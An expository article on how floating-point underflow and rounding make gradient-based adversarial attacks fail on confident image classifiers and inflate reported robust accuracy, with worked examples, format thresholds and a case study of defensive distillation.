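# How floating-point precision affects gradient-based adversarial attacks and measured robustness

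## What does an attack compute, and how do computers store the numbers?

A gradient-based adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier output the wrong class. The attacker calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss (a measure of the classifier's error) responds to each component of the input, such as each pixel value in an image. The attacker then shifts the input in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers use these attacks mainly to test classifiers. They attack a classifier on a set of inputs and report the share that it still classifies correctly. Computers calculate the gradient in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and covers a limited range of magnitudes. If that arithmetic turns the gradient into zero or distorts it badly enough, the attack can fail on a classifier that a small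 change would have fooled, and the reported share is then too high.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input x′ that a classifier gets wrong even though it lies close to an input x that the classifier gets right. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define "close" as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance measure and ε is the perturbation budget. The two common distances for images are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested several defences at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the usual 256 brightness levels. The budget rests on the assumption that such a small change does not alter the image's true class.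 Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect this limit, but they defend the definition by arguing that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. Ideally, the attack would use the worst perturbation within the budget, but finding it exactly is usually intractable. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Evaluators therefore use an attack to search for the worst case. A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can run the classifier on the perturbed input x′ and see the wrong class. When an attack fails, however, a stronger one might still find an adversarial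 example within the same budget, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Suppose a classifier gets 820 of 1,000 images right and an attack breaks 300 of them, leaving a score of 52%. If a second attack breaks 60 of the remaining 520, the score falls to 46%, and no further attack can raise it. A lower bound requires a proof, or certificate, that no x′ within the budget changes the output, and such proofs often take too much computation even for networks of modest size.

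The upper bound can be loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is now a standard benchmark. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

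### From logits to a gradient

A classifier with K classes outputs K scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and its answer is the class with the largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class y:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The loss is close to zero when the classifier puts nearly all the probability on the true class, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying every logit by a constant larger than one makes them more extreme without changing the predicted class. The logit gap Δ, the largest logit minus the second largest, summarizes how extreme the probabilities are. The second most likely class has exp(−Δ) times the probability of the most likely class. *Theoretical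 Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this gap the central quantity of its error analysis.

The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which Croce and Hein write as

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

Each ∇z_i points in the direction in input space that raises logit i fastest. Following the sum lowers the true class's logit with weight 1 − p_y and raises every other logit with weight p_i. Since 1 − p_y equals the sum of the other probabilities, all these weights are small when the classifier is confident in the true class.

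Take an "image" of two pixels, x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, and a classifier with three classes whose logits are z_A = 3x₁ + x₂, z_B = x₁ + x₂ and z_C = −2x₁ + 2x₂. The logits come to 2, 1 and 0, so the gap is 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If A is the true class, the loss is −log 0.665 = 0.408. The gradients of the logits are just their coefficients, which gives

∇CE = −0.335·(3, 1) + 0.245·(1, 1) + 0.090·(−2, 2) = (−0.940, 0.090).

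To raise the loss, the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way of using this gradient is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. For an ℓ∞ budget one step is

x_new = Proj( x_old + α · sign(∇CE) ),

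where α is the step size, sign replaces each component of the gradient by −1, 0 or +1, and Proj moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. In practice Proj clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. The sign appears because, when every pixel may move by at most α, the largest first-order gain comes from moving each one by the full α in its favourable direction. For an ℓ2 budget the best direction is the gradient itself, so the attacker divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length, as Chan (2020) sets out in a university lecture, and steps a distance α along the result. Attackers commonly begin from a random point inside the budget and repeat the step many times.

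With α = 0.1, the sign step moves the example from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6) and raises the loss from 0.408 to 0.528. An ℓ2 step of length 0.1 moves it to about (0.400, 0.510) and raises the loss to 0.515. The ℓ2 step mostly changes the first pixel because the gradient is much larger for that pixel.

Now let the ℓ∞ budget be ε = 0.35 and continue with sign steps. After three steps the point is (0.2, 0.8), where class A still leads with a logit of 1.4 against 1.2 for class C. The fourth step would reach (0.1, 0.9), which is outside the budget, so projection moves the point to (0.15, 0.85). There the logits are 1.3, 1.0 and 1.4, and the classifier outputs C, which had the lowest logit at the start. An attacker who stopped after three steps would have counted this input as robust. With a budget of 0.3 the attack would also fail, but because no adversarial example exists. In both cases the evaluator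 sees only that the attack failed.

The second component of the gradient in this example equals p_C. If p_C were so small that the computer stored it as zero, the attack would never change the second pixel. The attack would end at (0.15, 0.5), and the classifier would still output A.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. Croce and Hein later identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two weaknesses of standard PGD that lead to overestimated robustness.

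Both kinds of step discard the magnitude of the gradient. In exact arithmetic, an attacker could multiply the gradient by 10⁻³⁰ and take the same step. But a gradient of exactly zero produces no step in the ℓ∞ case and a division of zero by zero in the ℓ2 case. Whether a small gradient is usable depends on how the computer stores it.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two: a sign, a whole number with a fixed count of bits (the significand), and a power of two (set by the exponent). Nicholas Higham's textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002) illustrates the idea with a toy system that has three significant bits. From 1 upwards its numbers are

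1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.

The spacing doubles at each power of two, so the gaps grow roughly in proportion to the numbers and the relative precision stays about the same. Below 1, the spacing keeps halving until the exponent reaches its minimum at 0.25. Numbers from 0.25 up are called normal. Their leading bit is 1, and they use all three bits. Between zero and 0.25 the system has only three numbers, 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.1875. These are called subnormal. Their significands have leading zeros and hence fewer significant digits, and their spacing no longer shrinks towards zero.

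Most exact results fall between two storable numbers, so the computer has to pick one. The default rule in IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow, is round-to-nearest, with ties going to the number whose last bit is zero. In the toy system, 2.7 becomes 2.5, a relative error of 7%. The largest relative error under this rule for a normal number is the unit roundoff u, which equals 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significant bits, or 12.5% in the toy system. Machine epsilon is the distance from 1 to the next larger number and is twice as big as u. The two are easy to confuse, and the choice between them changes published error bounds by a factor of two. Yu and colleagues use the machine epsilons, which are 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²³ and 2⁻⁵² for 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers.

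Four formats matter for machine learning. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, and Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, give their parameters:

| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal number | Smallest subnormal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 (half precision) | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
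| bfloat16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 9.18 × 10⁻⁴¹ (often unsupported) |
| float32 (single precision) | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.40 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| float64 (double precision) | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.22 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 4.94 × 10⁻³²⁴ |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. Float16 is more precise, but its smallest normal number is about 0.00006. Bfloat16 has the same exponent range as float32 but only about three decimal digits of precision, compared with eight for float32 and sixteen for float64, according to *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020). Boldo and colleagues write that bfloat16's designers chose range over precision because experiments at Google suggested that training a neural network is more sensitive to exponent range than to precision.

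### What rounding does to a calculation

Numerical analysts describe the effect of rounding with the standard model. If a and b are floating-point numbers, op is one of the four arithmetic operations, and fl(·) denotes the computed result, then

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The bound is on relative error, so a float32 result near 10⁻³⁰ is as accurate in proportion to its size as one near 1. A gradient is therefore not inaccurate merely because it is small.

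The guarantee holds only while results stay in the normal range. Below that range the spacing between numbers is fixed, so rounding error is bounded only in absolute terms, by half the smallest subnormal number. Sums and differences that land there are exact, but products and quotients can have large relative errors. In float32, multiplying 10⁻³⁰ by 10⁻¹⁵ should give 10⁻⁴⁵, but the nearest storable number is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is off by 40%. Multiplying 10⁻³⁰ by 10⁻¹⁶ gives zero, an error of 100%.

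That last case, in which the computer stores a nonzero result as zero, is the kind of underflow that matters for attacks. IEEE 754 uses the word more broadly, for any inexact result below the smallest normal number. The standard requires subnormal numbers, but many systems flush them to zero for speed. On those systems, float32 results become zero below 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ instead of around 10⁻⁴⁵.

An intermediate result can underflow even when the final one would fit. Boldo and colleagues call this spurious underflow. Their example is the length of a vector, which an ℓ2 attack divides by. The gradient (10⁻³⁰, 10⁻³⁰) has a length of 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰, which is within float32's normal range. But the squares of its components are 10⁻⁶⁰, which float32 stores as zero, so a program that squares them directly will compute a length of zero. Dividing by the largest component before squaring avoids the problem.

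Absorption is the loss of a small number when the computer adds it to a much larger one, and it can happen even among numbers of ordinary size. In float32, 1 + 5 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1, because the next number after 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ away. The relative error of the sum is only 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the bound of the standard model, but the small number is lost completely. Blanchard and colleagues encounter this in the cross-entropy formula, where log(1 + z) evaluates to zero for small z although the right answer is close to z. Numerical libraries provide log1p, which computes log(1 + z) accurately.

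Cancellation happens when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers and their leading digits cancel, so earlier rounding errors make up a much larger part of the result. For example, float16 stores a true-class probability of 0.999 as 0.99902, an error of 0.002%. The difference 1 − p_y, one of the weights in the loss gradient, is then 0.00098 instead of 0.001, an error of 2.3%. All of this error comes from rounding p_y, because floating-point subtraction is exact whenever the two numbers are within a factor of two of each other. Every operation can therefore satisfy the standard model while the final result is badly wrong.

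In softmax, an unshifted exponential overflows, or exceeds the largest storable number, once a logit passes 88.7 in float32 or 11.0 in float16. Practical code therefore first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1. Blanchard and colleagues show that this shift loses essentially no accuracy. Exponentials that underflow after the shift are harmless to the loss, because the program would only have added them to 1, but an attack on a confident classifier depends on them for its direction.

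### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is any condition in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. The gradient may be zero or missing, or it may point in a misleading direction, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) illustrates. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking caused by how they were built. They list numerical instability among the causes, alongside operations that have no derivative and deliberate randomness. Carlini and colleagues stress that no kind of masking shrinks the set of adversarial perturbations. An attacker who obtains a usable gradient another way, such as by using a different loss function, can still find them.

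## When does the cross-entropy gradient become exactly zero?

The cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero when the logit gap is so large that the computer rounds the probability of every wrong class to zero. This happens at a gap of about 17 in float16, 103 in float32 and 744 in float64. These figures follow from the gradient formula and the smallest positive number each format can hold. Several common attack implementations fail at much smaller gaps.

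### The weights in the gradient

The loss, −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j), depends on the input only through the logits. The derivative of its second term with respect to any logit z_i is exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i. The first term adds −1 for the true class, so

∂CE/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂CE/∂z_i = p_i for every wrong class i.

The chain rule then gives the formula from the previous section:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

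Because the probabilities add up to 1, p_y − 1 equals −Σ_{i≠y} p_i. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y).

The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the input is a sum with one term for each wrong class. Each term is the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the gradient of the true class's logit, multiplied by the wrong class's probability.

Now suppose that the classifier is right about the input, so that z_y is the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_y) gives

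p_i = exp(z_i − z_y) / (1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y)).

The denominator is at least 1 and every wrong logit is at least Δ below z_y, so every weight is at most exp(−Δ). When Δ is large, the weight of the second most likely class is close to this bound. The largest weight is about 0.000045 at Δ = 10 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at Δ = 50.

A large gap between logits is not evidence of robustness. As Croce and Hein point out, multiplying the logits by a constant greater than 1 enlarges the gap. This scaling leaves the adversarial examples unchanged, but the gradient used to find them may become zero.

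### Underflow thresholds

In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu define λ as the gap Δ at which exp(−Δ) underflows. They give its value as about 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision. At these gaps, exp(−Δ) equals the smallest subnormal number, so if that number is 2⁻ᵐ, then λ = m ln 2. On systems that flush subnormal numbers to zero, 2⁻ᵐ is the smallest normal number instead.

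| Format | Smallest subnormal number | λ | Smallest normal number | λ with subnormals flushed to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 2⁻²⁴ | 16.64 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 9.70 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻¹³³ | 92.19 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 87.34 |
| float32 | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ | 103.28 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 87.34 |
| float64 | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ | 744.44 | 2⁻¹⁰²² | 708.40 |

Much hardware does not support bfloat16 subnormals, so 87.34 is the safer threshold for that format. Flushing subnormals to zero matters most in float16, where it lowers the threshold by more than 40%.

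Round-to-nearest raises the thresholds for subnormal numbers by ln 2, or about 0.69, because results between half the smallest subnormal and the smallest subnormal round up instead of down to zero. A correctly rounded float16 exponential therefore stays nonzero up to a gap of 17.33.

The size of the logit gradients also matters because the program multiplies each weight by one of them, so Yu and colleagues apply the underflow condition to the whole product. If the components of the logit gradients are around 0.001, the product underflows at a gap about 6.9 smaller than λ. Large logit gradients don't raise this gap above λ, because a weight already stored as zero gives a product of zero.

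The weight on the true class, p_y − 1, becomes zero at a much smaller gap Δ than the other weights do. This happens when 1 + exp(−Δ) rounds to 1, at a gap of about 7.6 in float16, 16.6 in float32 and 36.7 in float64. Between that gap and λ, the gradient is distorted but not zero.

Yu and Xu confirmed the thresholds on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At each of 100 PGD steps, they multiplied the logits by c = T/Δ, which held the scaled gap at a chosen value T. Under ordinary PGD, the classifier's robust accuracy was about 55%. Once T passed λ, measured robust accuracy rose to about 85%, the classifier's clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). This rise occurred at a different T in each of the three formats. Gaps this large occur in some published defences. Of the three that Yu and Xu examined, two had gaps below 10 and the third had gaps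 mostly above 103.

### What PGD does with a zero gradient

In an ℓ∞ attack, a zero gradient leaves the input unchanged because sign(0) = 0. Every later step gets the same zero gradient, so more steps don't help. The evaluator then counts every correctly classified input as robust, so measured robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. A random start helps only a little. It moves the input to a random point within the budget, but if the gap there is still above λ, the attack stays at that point and the whole run amounts to one random trial.

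A tiny nonzero gradient does no such harm to a sign-based attack, which uses only the gradient's signs and still moves each pixel by the full step α. In float32, the gradient is much smaller at a gap of 80 than at a gap of 1, but that difference in magnitude alone does not weaken the attack. In training, parameter updates are usually proportional to the gradient, so a very small gradient slows learning.

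### An example with a gap of 20

Take the two-pixel classifier from the previous section and multiply its logits by 20, so that z_A = 60x₁ + 20x₂, z_B = 20x₁ + 20x₂ and z_C = −40x₁ + 40x₂. Its decisions do not change. At (0.5, 0.5) the logits are now 40, 20 and 0, so the gap is 20. The wrong classes have probabilities p_B = 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ and p_C = 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁸. The exact gradient is

∇CE = p_B · (−40, 0) + p_C · (−100, 20) = (−8.2 × 10⁻⁸, 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷).

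Its signs are the same as before the scaling: darken the first pixel and brighten the second.

In float16 the smallest subnormal number is 5.96 × 10⁻⁸, about 29 times p_B. The computer stores both probabilities as zero, so the computed gradient is (0, 0) and the attack never leaves the starting point. The evaluator counts the input as robust, even though four sign steps with a budget of 0.35 reached an adversarial example when the logits were smaller. The first component of the exact gradient, 8.2 × 10⁻⁸, is large enough for float16 to store as a nonzero number, but the program rounds the probability to zero before multiplying it by 40.

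A random start sometimes avoids the zero gradient. The gap to class B is 40x₁, so the float16 gradient is nonzero wherever x₁ is below about 0.433. About 40% of uniformly random starting points within the budget of 0.35 meet that condition. An attack with several random restarts could therefore make progress on this input, while an attack that starts from the original image can't.

In float32 both probabilities are normal numbers. A program that evaluates Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y) gets the correct signs and moves to (0.4, 0.6), where the gap has fallen to 16. Automatic differentiation, however, normally computes p_A − 1 as a separate weight. Float32 rounds p_A to 1, so the term for class A drops out, leaving (4.1 × 10⁻⁸, 4.1 × 10⁻⁸), which has the wrong sign for the first pixel. This error comes from rounding, not underflow, and the gradient is still nonzero. A gap well below λ therefore does not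 guarantee an accurate gradient.

### Dividing by the length of the gradient

An ℓ2 attack can fail at a smaller gap Δ, because programs normally compute the gradient's length by first squaring its components. If the logit gradients are of order one, the components are of order exp(−Δ) and their squares are of order exp(−2Δ), so the squares underflow at half the usual threshold. This happens at a gap of about 52 in float32, or 44 if the system flushes subnormals, and about 8 in float16. The computed length is then zero even though the gradient is not, and dividing the gradient by this length produces infinities.

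Programmers guard against division by zero with a small constant, and the constant can stop the attack before the squares underflow. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for the neural-network framework PyTorch, adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the length in its ℓ2 version of PGD. A gradient g then produces a step of length

α · ‖g‖ / (‖g‖ + 10⁻¹⁰),

which falls to half of α when ‖g‖ is 10⁻¹⁰. For a gradient of length exp(−Δ), that is a gap of 23. For Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's variant of PGD with an automatic step size, Torchattacks adds 10⁻¹² instead, which moves the halfway point to a gap of about 28. The attack library CleverHans handles the problem in another way. In IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, a French research institute's copy of the CleverHans step function, the sum of squares has a floor of 10⁻¹². The length therefore has a floor of 10⁻⁶, and steps shorten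 once the gap passes about 14.

The following table gives the resulting step as a share of the intended length, for a gradient of length exp(−Δ):

| Gap Δ | Torchattacks PGD | Torchattacks Auto-PGD | CleverHans copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.97% | 100% | 31% |
| 20 | 95% | 99.95% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 12% | 93% | 0.001% |
| 30 | 0.09% | 9% | below 0.001% |

By default, Torchattacks' ℓ2 PGD uses a random start, then ten steps of 0.2, within a budget of 1. At a gap of 30, the ten steps together would move the image by less than 0.002 unless the gap shrank during the attack, so almost all of the perturbation would come from the random start. A user could not tell this from the output. The CleverHans copy checks that every step has the right length, but the check skips gradients at or below the floor.

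Switching from float32 to float64 does not help, because the constants stay the same. In float16, the constants 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹² are too small to store, so they round to zero and no longer prevent division by zero.

Auto-PGD is also vulnerable because it uses the value of the loss as well as the gradient. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the recent steps. In a standard float32 implementation, the loss is exactly zero at any gap above about 16.6, because 1 + exp(−Δ) rounds to 1. If an attack had narrowed the gap from 60 to 30 by the first checkpoint, the loss would still be zero, so Auto-PGD would halve the step size and return to the starting point.

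### Averaging the loss over a batch

Attack programs usually process many images at once, and PyTorch's cross-entropy function returns the mean loss over the batch by default. Averaging N losses divides each image's gradient by N, which lowers the underflow threshold λ by ln N. For N = 128, λ falls by 4.85, from 16.64 to 11.78 in float16 and from 103.28 to 98.43 in float32. The gap at which Torchattacks' ℓ2 PGD takes half-length steps falls by the same amount, from 23 to 18. Summing the losses avoids the reduction without extra computation, because one image's loss ordinarily does not depend on another image's pixels. Torchattacks averages the loss in its ℓ2 PGD and sums it in Auto-PGD, so batch size can affect the two attacks differently.

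In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Redgrave and Crum measured how batch size affects the strength of attacks on four image classifiers, using the 10,000 photographs in the ImageNetV2 test set. They ran a one-step attack and a 32-step PGD attack under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, in batches of 1 to 128 images, and averaged each result over five runs. Attacks were weaker in larger batches. The success rate fell most for ℓ2 PGD on InceptionV3, from 94.54% for single images to 85.47% for batches of 128. The drop disappeared when they summed the losses instead of averaging them.

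Repeating the runs with 16-bit arithmetic weakened the attacks at every batch size. In large batches, however, 16-bit attacks with a summed loss were often more successful than 32-bit attacks with an averaged loss.

Redgrave and Crum attribute the drop to vanishing gradients. Their comparison of sum and mean is good evidence that dividing by N is responsible, but underflow of the softmax weights is unlikely to explain the 32-bit results. In float32, dividing by 128 turns nonzero weights into zero only when the logit gap is between about 98 and 103, and few images probably fall in that range. A constant in the ℓ2 normalisation would fit the results better, since it takes effect at much smaller gaps and would explain why the drop was largest for the ℓ2 attacks. This is a conjecture, because Redgrave and Crum report neither the logit gaps nor such a constant. It also would not explain the smaller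 drop for the ℓ∞ attacks, because dividing a gradient by 128 does not change its signs unless some components become zero.

### Softmax and logarithm in two steps

Some programs compute the softmax and then take its logarithm. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.functional.log_softmax* describes this as "slower and numerically unstable" compared with a single function that does both. For an untargeted attack on a confident and correct classifier, the two-step version does not by itself lower λ, because the derivative of log p_y is 1/p_y, which is close to 1, and the derivative of the softmax still supplies the weights p_i.

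The two-step version fails when the probability inside the logarithm is zero. This can happen in a targeted attack, which minimises −log p_t to make the classifier output a particular wrong class t. If the logit of class t is more than λ below the largest logit, the computer stores p_t as zero. The logarithm is then minus infinity, and the backward calculation multiplies infinity by zero, which is undefined. A combined function avoids this by computing log p_t directly from the logits, without dividing by p_t. It weights the gradient of the target logit by about −1 and, if the classifier is confident, that of the leading logit by about +1, so the gradient has its full size.

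### Mixed precision

Some frameworks offer mixed-precision modes, which run some operations in 16 bits for speed and others in 32 bits for accuracy. According to PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* (2025), PyTorch's mode for NVIDIA graphics processors runs matrix multiplications and convolutions in float16, and softmax, log-softmax, cross-entropy and vector norms in float32. Because cross-entropy runs in float32, the threshold for a zero gradient might seem to be 103.

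But the logits usually come out of a float16 layer. The framework converts them to float32 for the loss, then has to convert the gradient back to float16 during the backward pass. PyTorch explains in a note on a related loss function that converting the inputs to float32 doesn't help "because that cast must be reversed in backward". In the example with a gap of 20, the float32 softmax would correctly produce p_B = 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, but the conversion to float16 would round it to zero before it reached the network. The effective threshold is again a gap of about 17.

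The standard remedy in training is to multiply the loss by a large number before the backward calculation and divide the gradient by it afterwards. PyTorch's scaling tool starts with a factor of 2¹⁶, which would raise the float16 threshold by 16 ln 2 = 11.1, to 27.7. But users have to add the tool separately, and the Torchattacks code for PGD and Auto-PGD computes the gradient of the unscaled loss. An attacker can scale the loss manually without dividing the gradient afterwards, because the sign function and ℓ2 normalisation both cancel a constant factor.

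On CPUs, PyTorch's list of operations that run in float32 includes cross-entropy but not softmax or log-softmax. Operations that aren't on any of the lists run in the format of their inputs, so softmax on 16-bit logits runs in 16-bit precision.

TensorFlow leaves more to the user. Under its float16 policy, a final layer with a built-in softmax computes the softmax in float16 unless the programmer sets that layer to float32. TensorFlow's *Mixed precision* labels the float16 version incorrect and shows how to separate the softmax from the layer before it. TensorFlow scales the loss automatically only inside its standard training function. Attack programs compute input gradients outside that function, so their loss is unscaled unless the programmer requests scaling. TensorFlow's *enable mixed precision graph rewrite* documents this limit on automatic scaling for an older interface.

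According to Intel's *Mixed Precision Training with PyTorch Autocast*, autocast on Gaudi accelerators runs softmax and log-softmax in bfloat16 and cross-entropy in float32 by default, and it does not support float16. Because bfloat16 has nearly the same range as float32, softmax weights stay nonzero up to a logit gap of at least 87, though with only about three significant digits.

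## Which published robustness scores were inflated by vanishing gradients?

Vanishing gradients inflated the published robustness scores of defensive distillation (a training method from 2015), a 2019 classifier trained by moving its decision boundary, and networks whose weights take only two values. Near-zero losses also raised the scores of undefended networks, although rounding probably distorted most of those networks' gradients without making them zero. Stronger attacks have since shown that all of these scores were too high.

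In each case, researchers rescaled the logits before computing the loss, usually by dividing them by a constant. This doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so the adversarial examples stay the same, but the gap Δ shrinks. If an attack fails before the division and succeeds after it, the original score was too high. It is less certain that underflow was the cause, because with three or more classes division also changes the direction of the exact gradient. Suppose two wrong classes have logits 20 and 40 below that of the true class. Their weights in the gradient differ by a factor of e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, so the less likely class has almost no influence. After division by 10 the factor is e², or about 7, and both classes influence the direction. To show that underflow caused the failure, a researcher also has to count the zeros in the gradient or repeat the attack in higher precision.

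### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network to imitate another of the same size, whereas distillation usually trains a small network to imitate a large one. They trained the first network with softmax(z/T) in place of softmax(z), where T is a constant called the temperature. They then trained the second to reproduce the first network's probabilities at the same temperature, and set T back to 1 when using it to classify new images.

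Papernot and colleagues reported that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attack aimed at a chosen wrong class succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and concluded that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to small changes. But the softmax weights alone would shrink by that factor if the logit gap grew by 69, because exp(−69) is about 10⁻³⁰.

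Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the size of the logits. The logits are divided by T during training, so the network learns to make them about T times larger to reach the same loss. When T is set back to 1, the larger logits are no longer scaled down. With T = 100, the mean ℓ1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 482, against 5.8 for an undistilled network. The difference between two logits can't exceed the ℓ1 norm of all the logits, so the undistilled network's average gap was at most 5.8.

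The attack that Papernot and colleagues used changes pixels in pairs, setting each one fully on or fully off. For each pair, it computes α, the pair's effect on the target class's score, and β, the pair's total effect on all the other scores. It picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. It stops when the classifier outputs the target class or when it has changed more than 112 pixels. The scores can be probabilities or logits, and the attack fails on distilled networks with both, for different reasons.

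The version that uses probabilities fails because its gradients vanish. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that the wrong classes' probabilities are usually so small that they underflow, or round to zero, in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient does the same. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had run this version against distilled networks. Its selection rule makes underflow happen sooner. Probabilities add up to 1, so β equals −α and the attack ranks pairs by α². That square underflows in float32 once the target's logit is about 52 below the largest, half the usual threshold.

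The version that uses logits involves no exponentials, so its gradients can't vanish in this way. Carlini and Wagner blame its failure on the equal weight it gives to every change in a logit. If a pixel would raise the target class's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects it, even though the second change would barely affect the probabilities. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger. But larger logits alone can't explain the failure, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies both α and β by 100, which leaves the ranking of the pairs unchanged. The distilled network must also differ from an ordinary one in some other way.

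Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by using the gradient of the probabilities and dividing the logits by T before the softmax. They also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β and changed one pixel at a time. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The success rate doesn't isolate the numerical effect, because they also changed the selection rule. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network, but they call this comparison unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

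Carlini and Wagner come closer to isolating the cause in their longer paper, where they also examine an attack that minimises the cross-entropy loss with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. The attack failed on distilled networks because the gradient was zero. They report that it works again if the attacker divides the logits by T and changes nothing else, but they give no success rate. The failure probably also depended on the attack code, since a targeted attack like this one loses its gradient only if the program computes the softmax and its logarithm in separate steps.

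Two other results do not fit a purely numerical explanation. The first involves the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. FGSM also had zero gradients on distilled networks, but dividing the logits by T did not make the attack work, and Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain why. FGSM may be too weak for the task, since their targeted version reached a randomly chosen class on only 42% of images even on the undistilled MNIST network.

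In the original work, the attack's success on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and about 0.5% at T = 100. If logits grow in proportion to T, a typical image's logits have an ℓ1 norm of about 29 at T = 5, so even the squared probabilities stay far above the smallest float32 number. Underflow can explain the attack's near-total failure at T = 100 but probably not most of the drop at T = 5.

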